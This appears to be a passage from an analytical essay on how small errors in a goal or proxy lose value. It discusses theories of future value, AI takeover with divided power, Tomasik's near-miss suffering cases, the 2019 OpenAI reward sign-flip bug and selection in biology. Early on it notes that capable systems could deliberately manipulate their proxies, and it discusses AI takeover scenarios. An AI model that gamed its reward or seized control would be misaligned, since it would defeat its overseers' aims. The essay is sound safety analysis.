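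The harm also depends on what the system can reach. A bad answer in these experiments scores zero and affects nobody, and the developers can go back to the model from step 240. An agent that runs a power grid can cause damage that restoring an earlier checkpoint would not undo. In Marklund and colleagues' example, only a capable coding agent could do serious harm, because an incompetent one would struggle to get a change accepted. But more capable agents may also be better at understanding what people intended, as the smaller gaps in SpecBench suggest. None of these experiments measures whether that understanding grows faster than the capacity for harm.

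Finally, a system could deliberately manipulate its proxy. Gao and colleagues thought their models were too weak to do this, and warned that their formulas might no longer hold once models became capable of it. The smooth decline they measured is therefore poor evidence that a much stronger system would also lose value gradually.

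## How much of the best achievable future does a small moral error lose?

In the experiments on trained models, researchers could measure how much value a proxy had lost because they had a better judge to compare it with. Nobody has such a judge for the future of civilisation, so any estimate of how much value a moral error would lose has to rely on theories of value. Moorhouse and MacAskill (2025), in *No Easy Eutopia*, work through the main theories and conclude that a civilisation could avoid extinction, grow immensely rich and give nearly everyone what they want, and still lose most of the value it could have had.

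One scale for the value of futures sets extinction at 0 and the *best feasible future* at 1. The best feasible future is the one at the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go. Every other future is scored by comparing it with a gamble between these two. For example, a future is worth 0.3 if it is exactly as good as a 30 per cent chance of the best feasible future and a 70 per cent chance of extinction. A future worth at least 0.5 is *mostly great*, and one worth at least 0.9 is a *eutopia*. A future worth less than 0.5 counts as a catastrophic loss, because it misses more than half the value of the best feasible one.

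This makes the claim demanding. Anyone who thinks that a pleasant, free and wealthy future is worth less than half the maximum must also think that a gamble with a 60% chance of eutopia and a 40% chance of extinction would be better. Moorhouse and MacAskill admit that this is unintuitive. They add that a gamble can be better without being permissible, since it may be wrong to take such risks with other people's lives.

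### Moral errors in an abundant world

The test case is a "common-sense utopia" of a hundred billion happy people who live in peace and can do almost anything they like. Science advances safely, Earth is a natural paradise, and few animals suffer. Someone who mainly wants people to live as they choose might think this is about as good as a future can get.

A good future could still be far too small. If every happy life adds to the total value, a galaxy full of happy people could be worth billions of times as much as a civilisation that stays in one solar system. People in that solar system would have no reason to notice the loss, because extra people elsewhere would not make them better off.

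Digital minds raise a harder problem, because they could greatly outnumber humans. If people own them as they own software today, most of the population may have much worse lives than they could. If digital minds get full voting rights, they may soon outvote humans, which would lose nearly everything on a view that gives special weight to human values. Each policy is ruinous on some moral view, and there may be no compromise that is safe on every view.

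Theories of wellbeing would also disagree more in practice than they do now. Hedonists hold that only conscious experience matters, while others also value goods such as knowledge and friendship. Both views currently give similar advice, since health and money help people have good experiences and obtain these other goods. But a civilisation that can design new kinds of mind could fill the future with beings in constant bliss who know nothing and love nobody. A hedonist might consider that future close to perfect, while those who also value knowledge and friendship would consider it almost worthless.

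Even an error in a single number, such as the discount rate, could be enough. The following example is a variant of one in MacAskill (2025), from *Better Futures*, the series to which the essay belongs. Suppose a policy makes the year 2101 better by one unit and every year from 2300 onwards worse by half a unit, for a million years. Decision-makers in 2100 who discount the future by 2 per cent a year count the later losses as 0.44 units and accept the policy. Without discounting, the losses are almost 500,000 units.

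To show that such errors are common, Moorhouse and MacAskill point out that most people since the rise of agriculture have lived in societies with grave wrongs, such as slavery, which often seemed normal at the time. Many moral outlooks also condemn the present for factory farming, abortion or the millions of children who die of easily preventable diseases. This is good evidence that a society can miss a serious moral error. But a list of errors compiled from many outlooks exaggerates the danger according to any one of them. For example, a hedonist wouldn't object to a future full of blissful machines, and someone who thinks digital minds feel nothing has no reason to worry about who owns them.

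### When small errors multiply

Each of those errors is large by the standards of the view that condemns it. Moorhouse and MacAskill also offer a model in which modest shortfalls can have the same effect. The value of the future is the product of several factors, such as happiness, autonomy and diversity, each with a score between 0 and 1. If ten factors each reach 90 per cent, the future is worth

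0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35,

or 35 per cent of the maximum. With fifty factors at 90 per cent, it is worth 0.5 per cent. To keep half the value, each of the ten would have to reach 93 per cent, and each of the fifty 98.6 per cent. One very low score does similar damage. Six factors at 0.94, 0.98, 0.03, 0.89, 0.99 and 0.87 average 0.78, but their product is 0.02.

Moorhouse and MacAskill illustrate the model with five independent factors, each equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The average future is then worth 0.03. By their definition, the best feasible future is worth about 0.64, and only 0.6 per cent of futures reach half of that. These figures depend heavily on how widely the factors vary. If each always fell between 0.8 and 1, more than nine futures in ten would be mostly great.

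The factors may not be independent, because a wise and careful society would probably do well on many of them at once. If the original five factors always had equal scores, about 13 per cent of futures would be mostly great, which is some twenty times as many as if they were independent, but most futures would still fall short. Once the scores are known, correlation makes no difference, so ten factors at 90 per cent leave 35 per cent of the value whether or not they are correlated.

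A more serious doubt is whether the factors should be multiplied at all. In a product, a 10 per cent shortfall in one factor removes 10 per cent of the total value. If value were the average of ten factors, the same shortfall would remove 1 per cent, and ten such shortfalls would remove 10 per cent. Multiplication suits errors that reduce the value of everything else. For example, if the beings who fill the future turn out not to be conscious, their apparent friendships and discoveries may be worth nothing. Multiplication is much less suitable for goods that people can enjoy separately, such as music and mountains.

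Moorhouse and MacAskill defend the multiplicative model with two analogies. Personal wealth is distributed roughly as it would be if many separate advantages multiplied together. And someone whose life is excellent except for severe depression or chronic pain may be closer to an average level of wellbeing than to the best. But wealth is only a means to other things, and a good friendship keeps much of its worth for someone in chronic pain. The analogies make a partly multiplicative model plausible, but they don't indicate how many factors there are.

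The product also cannot represent a future worse than extinction, because scores between 0 and 1 never multiply to a negative number. Allowing negative scores would not help, because two negative scores would multiply to a positive number. A better model has to subtract harms from goods.

Moorhouse and MacAskill say that a future worth half a per cent of the maximum could still be truly wonderful in absolute terms. The low score matters mainly for setting priorities. MacAskill supposes that humanity has an 80 per cent chance of surviving this century and that a surviving future is worth 10 per cent of the maximum on average. Removing all risk to survival would then add 2 per cent of the maximum. Making every surviving future as good as possible would add 72 per cent, which is 36 times as much. But this compares complete solutions to both problems, and he thinks the strongest argument against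 his position is that it is hard to make progress on improving surviving futures.

### Fussy and easygoing views

How much value a flaw destroys depends on the theory of value used to judge it. Moorhouse and MacAskill call a moral view *easygoing* if a wide range of futures come close to the best by its standard, and *fussy* if only a narrow range do. Roughly, a view is fussy if the chance of a mostly-great future is below 1 per cent, assuming humanity survives and people try no harder than they do today to bring about the very best outcomes.

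On a *linear* view, value grows in proportion to the resources that people use well. Total utilitarianism, which adds up everyone's wellbeing, is the standard example. About 20 billion galaxies are within humanity's eventual reach, so a perfect society that filled only the Milky Way would achieve about one 20-billionth of the attainable value. To achieve most of that value, people would have to settle most of those galaxies and put most of the resources there to something close to their best use.

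Moorhouse and MacAskill expect a few uses of resources to be far better than nearly all others. In a survey they cite, over half the respondents rated their most intense experience at least twice as intense as their second most intense. The survey is weak evidence about minds that nobody has built yet. But Moorhouse and MacAskill also argue that their conclusion doesn't require certainty, because a fair chance that some uses are enormously better than the rest is enough to dominate the average.

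On a *bounded* view, value levels off towards a ceiling. How much a small error loses depends on what the ceiling applies to. If it applies to the value of a single civilisation, a civilisation near the ceiling could waste most of its resources and lose very little. But if it applies to the value of the whole universe, which is probably vast and may contain many other civilisations, humanity changes the total only slightly. Any smooth curve is almost straight over so short a distance, so using half as many resources well adds about half as much value, just as on a linear view.

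The ceiling might instead apply only to the difference humanity makes. If the ceiling is low enough for humanity to approach, the result depends on how the view combines goods and bads. Suppose n good star systems are worth n/(n + 1), so that a common-sense utopia around one star is halfway to the ceiling. *Separate aggregation* applies this curve to the goods and the bads separately, then subtracts the result for the bads from the result for the goods. *Joint aggregation* subtracts the bads from the goods first, then applies the curve to what is left. The table compares these views for a reachable universe of 10²² stars, counting all good systems as equally good and each bad system as equally bad.

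| Future | Linear | Bounded, separate | Bounded, joint |
|---|---|---|---|
| One good star system, the rest empty | 10⁻²² | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| One good galaxy, the rest empty | 5 × 10⁻¹¹ | 1 | 1 |
| 100 bad star systems, the rest good | 1 | 0.01 | 1 |
| 40 per cent bad, 60 per cent good | 0.2 | 0 | 1 |

Separate aggregation is undemanding about goods but extremely strict about bads. A single bad star system in the whole reachable universe halves the value. As a share of today's global wealth, which MacAskill puts at $400 trillion, that is like spending four millionths of a cent on something bad.

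Only joint aggregation with a low ceiling is easygoing throughout, and Moorhouse and MacAskill find it implausible. On this view, if a million galaxies of misery exactly balance the universe's goods, the future is worth zero, the same as extinction, but adding one common-sense utopia around one star makes it mostly great. Bounding only humanity's contribution is also awkward, because it can rank one option above another even when the second is at least as likely to reach any given level of total value and more likely to reach some levels.

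Fussy views have odd implications too. Under separate aggregation, a universe full of flourishing is nearly worthless if it contains a hundred bad star systems. On a linear view, a 0.001 per cent chance of a near-best future, with extinction otherwise, is far better than a guaranteed common-sense utopia. The argument that value is fussy therefore rests on a judgement about which oddity is easiest to accept. It also covers only views that can compare every pair of futures and that satisfy the standard rules for ranking gambles. MacAskill thinks most people today probably don't have a ranking of futures that meets these conditions.

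Someone who cannot decide between the views might average them. In one of Moorhouse and MacAskill's examples, common-sense utopia is worth 0.0001 on a linear view and 0.8 on each of two bounded views. With equal confidence in all three, the average is 0.53, which barely counts as mostly great. But this average assumes that the gap between extinction and the best feasible future matters equally on each view. Moorhouse and MacAskill favour methods that make the gap larger on the linear view, which lowers the average.

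### Reaching a narrow target

A narrow target can still be a likely outcome if people aim for it. Very few ways of shaping metal produce an aeroplane, yet aeroplanes are common because engineers looked for a shape that would fly. The companion essay, Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), discusses whether people might reach a mostly-great future in the same way.

People could all come to agree, but this would require most of those with power to reach the right moral view, care enough to act on it, and do so before earlier decisions or competition had settled the future. Forethought considers this unlikely. People already agree about the value of health, wealth and freedom, but these are useful for almost any purpose. Once everyone has plenty of them, people will turn to their ultimate goals, where they agree much less. Today's agreement may also be partly due to how little people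 have reflected so far, and their views may move further apart as they reflect more.

How likely people are to agree depends partly on whether there are objective moral truths. If there are, they might strike most people as alien. People could then learn the truth without wanting to follow it, or avoid learning it in case it changed what they wanted. If there are none, the right view for each person is presumably whatever that person would endorse after careful reflection, and different people might endorse different views. Even two classical utilitarians might disagree about which experiences were best.

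Wealth might make altruism more common, because selfish wants tend to take less money to satisfy than altruistic ones. A very rich person with even a weak wish to do good might then spend nearly everything on it. Forethought accepts this as some reason to expect a larger altruistic share of spending in future, but not to expect most resources to go to altruistic ends. Current behaviour is weak evidence against a large increase. The share of their money that people give away varies very little with wealth, and billionaires give away only around $50 billion a year, about 6 per cent of what their wealth would earn at a 5 per cent return. Some selfish wants, such as the wish to own more galaxies than a rival, also have no limit.

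Forethought finds trade more promising because it can work even if only a minority holds the right view. Suppose most people want a common-sense utopia and a few are total utilitarians. The majority could take the Milky Way and the minority all the other galaxies, and both groups would get nearly everything they wanted. Groups can also share the same resources. For example, people who value only bliss and people who value only wisdom could agree to create beings who are both blissful and wise.

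Several conditions have to hold for this to produce a mostly-great future:

- At least about one person in a million, weighted by power, holds the right view and wants to act on it.
- Power is spread widely enough that these people have something to trade.
- The parties can rely on one another to keep their agreements.
- The majority does not ban the things that the minority values most.
- Nobody extorts concessions by threatening to create what others find terrible, or at least nobody carries out such a threat.

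Even then, if the right view and its main rivals are all linear, trade adds little to what each group could do with its own share. Each group wants as many galaxies as it can get and has its own exact plan for them. Forethought illustrates this with two people who both value worship but have different gods. Each has less to offer the other than either could offer an environmentalist.

The outcome on a linear view therefore depends on how much its supporters own before any trade. Forethought's rough guess is that if one person in 1,000 has altruistic preferences, altruists will be about one in 100 of the people with any kind of linear preferences. If the altruists all held the right view and controlled a matching 1 per cent of resources, they would achieve about 1 per cent of the attainable value.

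Forethought concludes that if people can prevent destructive threats, trade falls short only on linear views. If some threats are carried out, trade also falls short on most bounded views, because even a small amount of deliberate harm spoils the result. These arguments led MacAskill to raise his estimate of the average value of the future, given survival, from below 1 per cent of the maximum to between 5 and 10 per cent. The new estimate is a matter of judgement, and it still implies losing at least 90 per cent of the achievable value.

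### Power in many hands

All of this assumes that someone with the right values has power to bargain with. In his essay on value fragility and AI takeover, Carlsmith considers a harder case, in which many agents share power and none has quite the same values as an outsider who has no power. He notes that people often expect the outsider to do better in this case than under a single agent with slightly wrong values, but he has no strong explanation of why that would be so. With more agents, one is more likely to share the outsider's values, but Carlsmith's case assumes that none does.

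If the agents merge their aims through bargaining, they may act like a single optimiser with another slightly wrong goal. Suppose instead that ten agents divide the universe equally, and each turns its tenth into its own ideal. By the outsider's standard, nine of these ideals are worth nothing, and the tenth would be worth 0.8 if it filled the universe. If an ideal's value is proportional to the share of the universe it fills, the divided universe is worth 0.08. The average result would also be 0.08 if one agent, chosen at random, took everything, so dividing the universe removes the risk without raising the expected value.

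Other outsiders would judge the same division differently. For someone with a bounded view and joint aggregation, a tenth of the universe is more than enough to bring value close to its upper bound, so division turns a one-in-ten chance of a near-best future into a near certainty. With separate aggregation, division could make matters worse, because each extra agent might create something bad, and a tiny amount of bad is enough to ruin the total.

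The agents might also care a little about what the outsider wants. Carlsmith thinks some such "niceness" could fairly easily prevent the loss, especially when the outsider's wishes take few resources to satisfy. One generous agent could use a minute part of its share to provide a home, good company and a very long life. That might be enough for someone with ordinary wishes, but a total utilitarian would value the same gift in proportion to its size, as almost nothing.

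## Can a near miss be worse than a complete miss?

The estimates of future value so far have run from 0, for extinction, to 1, for the best feasible future. But a future with enough suffering is worse than extinction, and a nearly right goal may be more likely to produce such a future than a goal unrelated to human values.

If the meal planner's score rewarded only plans whose dishes come in alphabetical order, the household would get odd menus, but nothing in the score would favour bad food. If the score were instead exactly right except for a minus sign in front, the planner would pick the most expensive, dullest and least nutritious meals available. It could find them only because the score, apart from the sign, accurately measures what the household wants.

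Brian Tomasik applies this reasoning to powerful AI in *Astronomical suffering from slightly misaligned artificial intelligence*, an essay on his website Reducing Suffering. An AI that maximises paperclips doesn't need people or animals for its goal, so its universe may contain few minds. An AI with values close to human ones would probably create a great many minds, and a mistake about how to treat them could cause suffering across galaxies. The true value V would then be negative, and the loss would exceed 100 per cent of what was attainable.

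### Tomasik's cases

In Tomasik's SignFlip case, an AI contains a perfect representation of V, but a cosmic ray or a programmer's mistake reverses its sign. The AI now maximises −V, which by definition leads to the worst outcome it can reach. This is the limiting case of a small error. Tomasik calls it a toy example and hopes it is unrealistic. Error-correcting memory would deal with cosmic rays, and independent teams could each write the goal and compare results to catch programming mistakes.

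In MisconfiguredMinds, which he considers slightly more realistic, people ask an AI to fill the reachable universe with happy creatures. Its concept of a happy mind is slightly wrong, so it builds abnormal brains that suffer from something like depression, anxiety or schizophrenia. Each region of space would contain far less suffering than under SignFlip, because the goal's sign isn't reversed and the AI isn't aiming for suffering.

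Tomasik also gives everyday examples of people doing harm by passing on a goal almost correctly. In 2016, an aide to John Podesta, chairman of Hillary Clinton's presidential campaign, asked the IT staff about a suspicious email. A staff member meant to reply that it was illegitimate but typed "legitimate", and hackers got into Podesta's account. A reply of gibberish would have done no damage.

Tomasik's other example is a trade that grew out of some Buddhists' tradition of freeing doomed animals. Organisations order birds in bulk to release, and hunters wait nearby to recatch them. If the buyers didn't care about birds, nobody would trap birds for this purpose. This is better evidence that near misses can backfire, although Tomasik presumes that human concern for animals still prevents more suffering than it causes.

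If such errors are likely enough, spreading good values can make things worse by those same values. Under SignFlip, persuading people that insects matter would add tormented insects to the future. In MisconfiguredMinds, concern for cows could have a similar effect. A cow has about 3 billion neurons and a human about 85 billion, so a computer might simulate 28 cows with the computing power needed for one person. Anyone who values a cow at more than a twenty-eighth of a human would then find more suffering in a universe of disturbed cows than in one of disturbed people.

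Tomasik compares the overall risk of a near miss to the Laffer curve, on which a government collects no revenue at a tax rate of either 0 or 100 per cent. The risk is roughly zero if nobody tries to give an AI human values, and zero again if everyone succeeds perfectly. It peaks somewhere in between, and further work on alignment raises the risk before that point and lowers it afterwards. Tomasik doesn't claim to know which side of the peak we are on. He thinks research on avoiding near misses would do more good than simply increasing or reducing all alignment research.

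### The reversed reward of 2019

A sign error of this kind happened at OpenAI. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) describe training a language model to continue passages from books in a positive and happy way. The model was a version of GPT-2 with 774 million parameters, according to OpenAI's *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019). The researchers used RLHF, with human labellers picking the best of four continuations. They instructed the labellers to treat sexually explicit or otherwise offensive text as strongly negative, even when its tone was positive.

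The language model was supposed to maximise r − βD, where r is the reward model's score, D is the KL divergence from the original model and β sets the strength of the penalty. A bug introduced while reorganising the code flipped the sign of the reward. That alone would usually have produced incoherent text, but the same bug also flipped the sign of the penalty. In effect, the model was trained to maximise −r − βD, which rewarded it for getting low ratings while staying close to natural language. It quickly learned to write only sexually explicit text, even when the passage it was continuing was innocent.

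The researchers were asleep during the training run and noticed the error only after it had finished. Ziegler and colleagues suggest copying Toyota's Andon cord, which lets factory workers halt a production line, so that any labeller could stop a run that was going wrong.

The output was so bad because the penalty kept the model producing texts that the reward model could score accurately, even as training pushed for the lowest scores. Without the penalty, the model would probably have ended up producing gibberish that the reward model happened to score even lower. Goodhart's law therefore offers some protection against a reversed goal, because extreme optimisation for low scores on an imperfect proxy can break its link to the true value, just as extreme optimisation for high scores can.

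The result, which Ziegler and colleagues call "maximally bad output", was maximally bad only by the labelling rules. Most people could think of worse things for a language model to write. The incident still shows that competent engineers can miss a one-symbol error that makes a working system do the opposite of what it was built to do.

### Keeping goals far from their opposites

Yudkowsky's *Separation from hyperexistential risk*, a page on the reference site Arbital last updated in 2017, proposes a more ambitious response than checking for sign errors. He calls a risk *hyperexistential* if the outcome would be worse than an AI quickly killing everyone and filling the universe with paperclips. He says an AI's design should be far from any design that would lead to such an outcome, so that no single simple failure turns one into the other.

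An AI that pursues an exact copy of V violates this principle, because a single error could make it pursue −V instead. Anyone who wants to force concessions from it can also threaten to bring about exactly the outcome that V ranks lowest.

Yudkowsky considers adding a decoy, W, to the AI's goal, V, so that the AI maximises V + W. W would treat something harmless as the worst possible event, such as the existence of a piece of paper with a particular string of characters on it. If the sign flipped, the AI would cover the universe with copies of that piece of paper. He thinks this would fail, because a capable AI would notice that the event is a risk only because its own goal mentions it, and would leave W out of any successor it built. A better decoy might be a harmless event that would occasionally happen anyway, weighted so that the AI put a little effort into preventing it and most of its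 effort into V.

He prefers to leave the dangerous information out. An early AI would carry out limited tasks and avoid any effect on the world that its operators had not approved. If people labelled examples for it, they would label both death and fates worse than death "bad". Reversing its goal would then not single out anything worse than paperclips.

The 2019 bug shows why the labels matter. The rule against explicit text was sensible, but it led the reward model to rate such text lowest, so the reversed model wrote explicit text.

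Yudkowsky does not ask designers to keep the same distance from ordinary extinction, because he thinks any AI powerful enough to save the world is unavoidably close to one that would destroy it. Its builders can only try to prevent the errors that would turn one into the other. He thinks designers can stay well away from fates worse than death, because most simple goals would kill everyone and far fewer would lead to something worse.

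The drawback is that an early AI could not learn human values in general, because a system that can work out V can also work out the minimum of V. A first system therefore could not use indirect normativity, which Yudkowsky had offered as a way around the fragility of hand-written goals.

In *Thoughts on Human Models*, a 2019 post, Kumar and Garrabrant favour more research on AI systems that do not model people, and discuss the drawbacks in more detail. They agree that the very worst outcomes of a bug depend on information about human preferences. They add that people can judge a system's work more independently if the system knows little about what impresses them. But such a system is hard to put to good use. A system that designs a city's transport has to know something about passengers, and even a set of puzzles reveals something about whoever wrote it. A system that only proved theorems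 or arranged atoms would avoid most of this, but it isn't obvious how people would use it to bring about a better future.

Developers who train language models on human writing have already given up the strongest form of separation, because that writing is full of information about what people dread. They can still control which of that information enters the goal, but this is weaker protection because a fault could connect the goal to knowledge the system already has.

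### How likely is a ruinous near miss?

SignFlip requires a goal that is right in every respect except its sign, and learned goals rarely go wrong that way. Suppose an AI learns ten attributes, and each has an illustrative, independent 5 per cent chance of being reversed. The chance that all ten are reversed is about one in ten trillion, so a complete reversal almost has to come from a single sign in the code, as it did at OpenAI, and engineers can test for that. The chance that exactly one is reversed is 32 per cent. That error is much milder, but it could still be terrible if the attribute is the avoidance of pain.

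The danger also depends on when the sign goes wrong. If it is wrong from the start of training, the system usually behaves badly while it is still weak, and its developers can switch it off. A flip is more dangerous in a system that is already very capable, which could happen if its makers attach a separately written goal to a finished planner. Most current systems acquire their skills and aims together, which makes such a late flip less likely. Nobody has measured the probability of any of these events.

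MisconfiguredMinds depends on a more ordinary mistake, but it also requires that the AI create minds on a vast scale and that nobody correct it. If AI systems learn a roughly human concept of happiness, they are unlikely to mistake severe depression for it. Subtler errors are easier to imagine, especially about kinds of mind that have never existed. The formal results on catastrophic proxies do not settle how likely such errors are.

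How bad a complete miss would be is also uncertain, because it might not leave the universe empty. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Reducing Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (2016) points out that outcomes in which humans die out could contain vastly different amounts of suffering. Tomasik notes that a paperclip maximiser might simulate people or animals in agony if that helped with its calculations, and nothing in its goal would count against this. The AI in MisconfiguredMinds, by contrast, might have absorbed enough human values to avoid the worst torments. Other near-miss AIs might misunderstand sentience and create far fewer sentient beings than people would. Tomasik concludes that near misses do not obviously carry more total risk of suffering than complete misses, and that he doesn't know enough to hold a firm opinion.

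He is somewhat less worried about drifting human values, because human brains are alike and ordinary instincts rule out the most extreme goals. But he also points to the long-standing belief that eternal torture is just. Accidents may not be the main danger. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Beginner’s guide to reducing s-risks*, on risks of astronomical suffering, reports the hypothesis that the most likely foreseeable causes of such suffering are agents with advanced technology who are willing to cause massive suffering to achieve their goals.

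### Why people rank the outcomes differently

Even people who agreed on all the probabilities could disagree about which miss is worse. The table shows four futures with made-up amounts of happiness and suffering, scored by three standards.

| Future | Happiness | Suffering | Equal weight | Suffering counts tenfold | Only suffering counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right goal | 100 | 1 | 99 | 90 | −1 |
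| Mild near miss | 60 | 10 | 50 | −40 | −10 |
| Disturbed minds | 10 | 60 | −50 | −590 | −60 |
| Alien goal | 0 | 2 | −2 | −20 | −2 |

The alien goal is better than the universe of disturbed minds by all three standards. The mild near miss is the second-best future if happiness and suffering count equally, but it is worse than the alien goal by the other two standards. This ranking depends on how empty the alien future is. If it contained 20 units of suffering instead of 2, the mild near miss would be better than the alien goal by all three standards.

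For someone who cares only about preventing suffering, a lifeless universe is as good as a future can get. Paperclips, staples and bare rock are equally acceptable, so this person has no reason to fear that a wrong goal will leave the universe empty of value. Compared with a lifeless universe, the result of trying to give an AI good values could be much worse but hardly any better.

Tomasik illustrates this with a calculation he calls simplistic. Suppose the future will by default contain a millionth of the suffering that is physically possible. An AI that minimises suffering can remove at most that millionth, but one with the sign reversed creates the full amount. If the chance of a reversal is p, expected suffering as a share of the possible maximum is p with the AI and 0.000001 without it. Building the AI therefore does net harm if p is above one in a million. The threshold equals the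 default share of suffering. If the future would otherwise contain a thousandth of the possible suffering, the AI would do net harm only if p were above one in a thousand.

People who also value happiness can tolerate a much larger risk. Let the right goal be worth 1, an alien goal 0 and a reversed goal −w. Aiming for the right goal is better than settling for an alien one if

(1 − p) − pw > 0, or p < 1/(1 + w).

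The attempt is worthwhile up to a 50 per cent chance of reversal if w is 1, but only up to a 1 per cent chance if w is 99. The disagreement about near misses is therefore partly about the value of w, which better engineering cannot settle.

No single moral view would be the safest to give an AI in both scenarios. Under SignFlip, a goal that counted only happiness would do the least harm, because reversing it would lead to a universe without happiness but not to one designed for torment. In MisconfiguredMinds, a goal that counted only suffering would be safer, because the AI would have no reason to fill the universe with minds.

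Some precautions appeal to people with very different values of w. Sotala and Gloor (2017), in *Superintelligence as a Cause or Cure for Risks of Astronomical Suffering*, argue that many value systems share an interest in preventing suffering on this scale. Lukas Gloor's *Suffering-focused AI safety* (2016), published by the Center on Long-Term Risk, adds that avoiding a set of bad outcomes is easier than achieving one very specific good one. Testing the sign of a reward and letting labellers halt a run have almost no drawbacks, so almost anyone should accept them. Building AI that never learns what people value has far greater drawbacks, and someone who weighs happiness and suffering equally would need to think a reversal quite likely before accepting them.

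## Does natural selection remove what does not help survival?

Natural selection has no goal, unlike the optimisers discussed so far, which were all given one. But it still fills a population with the lineages that leave the most descendants, and tiny differences between lineages add up over time. For example, two lineages might start at the same size, but one uses a little food and effort on play that does nothing for its survival. If this slows its growth by 0.1 percentage points per generation, the playful lineage will make up 27 per cent of the total after 1,000 generations and 0.0045 per cent after 10,000, or 45 animals in a population of a million.

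Parvinen and Dieckmann (2013), in *Self-extinction through optimizing selection*, give the formula behind these figures. If a lineage makes up a share p of the population, its share in the next generation is

vp / (vp + 1 − p),

where v is its growth factor divided by its rival's, here about 0.999. Starting from one half, the share after t generations is vᵗ/(1 + vᵗ). For small costs, only the cost multiplied by the number of generations matters, so a cost of 1 percentage point does in 1,000 generations what 0.1 points does in 10,000. Humans take about 250,000 years to get through 10,000 generations, while bacteria that divide every four hours take less than five.

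Natural selection tends to raise *fitness*, which commonly means the number of offspring an organism contributes, according to *Ronald Fisher and group selection*. Parvinen and Dieckmann define it more exactly as the long-term growth rate of a type while it is still rare, in the environment that the existing population creates. Neither definition includes happiness, knowledge or freedom. For anyone who cares about those things, fitness is a proxy, though nobody chose it.

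### What the arithmetic assumes

The playful lineage nearly disappears only under certain assumptions. The first is that offspring inherit the difference. If one in 10,000 of the faster lineage's offspring began to play in each generation, and their descendants also played, the playful share would settle at 10 per cent.

The reduction in growth also has to be constant. If play slowed growth by 0.1 points in good years and sped it up by the same amount in equally common bad years, the shares would hardly change.

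Third, the playful lineage must have no niche of its own. If it could eat something its rival couldn't digest, and this food could support a tenth of the population, its share would stop falling at around a tenth. Biologists call this *frequency-dependent* selection, meaning that a type's advantage varies with how common it is.

Finally, the resources used for play must bring no benefit. Play that taught young animals to hunt might add more to a lineage's growth than it took away, and then the lineage without play would shrink instead.

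Even when all four assumptions hold, luck matters more than a 0.1 per cent disadvantage in populations of fewer than about a thousand. A lineage's share can also fall while its numbers grow. If the playful lineage grew by 1 per cent a generation and nothing limited the total, it would be about 21,000 times its original size after 1,000 generations. But its numbers would fall if both lineages needed the same limited food or land. The same arithmetic applies to firms' routines or AI models that people copy at different rates, if the assumptions hold.

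### Traits that change together

Selection on one trait can also change other traits correlated with it. If large sparrows survive a storm better than small ones, and large sparrows have longer wings, the survivors will have longer wings on average even if wing length did not affect survival. Lande and Arnold (1983), in *The Measurement of Selection on Correlated Characters*, separate this immediate effect on the survivors from the genetic change in the next generation, which depends on what the offspring inherit. They estimate how individual fitness depends on several traits at once, and apply their method to shield bugs and to house sparrows in severe weather.

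The slope β of a trait is the change in relative fitness for each extra unit of that trait, with the other traits held constant. For two traits, the change in their averages over one generation is

- trait 1: G₁₁β₁ + G₁₂β₂
- trait 2: G₁₂β₁ + G₂₂β₂

Here G₁₁ and G₂₂ are the genetic variances of the two traits, and G₁₂ is their genetic covariance, which is positive if the genes that raise one trait tend to raise the other. The G₁₂β₁ term is the *correlated response*, the change in trait 2 caused by selection on trait 1.

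Suppose trait 1 is vigour, with a slope of 0.10, and trait 2 is playfulness, which reduces fitness and has a slope of −0.05. Both variances are 1. With no covariance, playfulness falls by 0.05 units per generation. With a covariance of 0.8, it rises by 0.03, because genes that increase vigour also tend to increase playfulness. With a covariance of −0.5, it would fall by 0.05 even if its own slope were zero. Selection can therefore preserve a useless trait or remove a harmless one. The protection from a positive covariance may not last, because a mutation that raised vigour without raising playfulness would spread.

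Experiments with microbes show losses of this kind, though the cause of each loss is harder to establish. *Loss of social behaviors by Myxococcus xanthus during evolution* (Velicer, Kroos and Lenski, 1998) describes 12 populations of a social soil bacterium kept for 1,000 generations in an unstructured habitat, where their social behaviour was of no use. That behaviour declined. A cost of 0.1 per cent would be too small to explain a change this fast. A mutant needs an advantage of nearly 2 per cent to grow from one cell in a hundred million to half the population in 1,000 generations. That advantage could come from losing the social behaviour or from another effect of the same mutation.

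Disuse damages some social traits but not others. *Testing the coordination hypothesis* describes amoebae that went through more than 200 cell divisions without reaching the social stage of their life cycle. Afterwards, the slugs they formed by clumping together migrated less, but the amoebae exploited one another less and produced more spores.

### Hens that share a cage

Hens kept in groups may peck each other, sometimes to death, and farmers commonly trim their beaks to limit the damage. An egg breeder who selects only for laying therefore ignores something that matters, a hen's effect on her neighbours. Experiments on selecting whole cages of hens began in 1982, when the geneticist William Muir started breeding a line of White Leghorns. He housed each family of hens with the same father in one cage and kept or rejected the whole family according to the group's performance (Muir, 1996,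 *Group selection for adaptation to multiple-hen cages*).

| Selected line, in shared cages | Generation 2 | Generation 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Annual mortality | 68% | 8.8% |
| Average days survived in the year | 169 | 348 |
| Eggs per living hen per day | 0.52 | 0.68 |
| Eggs per hen housed | 91 | 237 |

Most of the extra eggs came from hens living longer. They survived twice as many days, while their daily rate of laying rose by less than a third. Most of the improvement in survival had happened by the third generation. By the sixth generation, selected hens kept in groups died no more often than unselected hens kept alone, at 9.1 per cent.

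The unselected hens in that experiment lived alone, so the experiment doesn't rule out that conditions in the shared cages had improved. A later comparison put three lines in the same 12-bird cages, with untrimmed beaks and full light. Muir, Cheng and Croney (2014), in *Methods to address poultry robustness and welfare issues through breeding*, report that by 58 weeks of age, 20 per cent of the group-selected hens had died, compared with 54 per cent of the unselected line and 89 per cent of a commercial line. Breeders had selected the commercial line for productivity in single-bird cages. It laid the most eggs when each hen had her own cage, but the group-selected line laid the most in shared cages.

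This comparison does not isolate the effect of selecting individuals rather than groups. The commercial hens came from the same stock as the unselected line but had been through 20 more years of a company's breeding programme, which may have differed in other ways too. The death rates were also higher than on farms, where trimmed beaks and dim light limit pecking.

Aggression in the commercial line probably rose as a correlated response to selection for laying, with nothing in the breeding programme to limit it. According to *Shifting the Level of Selection in Science*, the most productive hens in a coop are the ones that attack the others, so a farmer who breeds from the best layers also breeds for aggression. This usual explanation also doesn't quite fit these birds, because a hen caged alone gains nothing from aggression.

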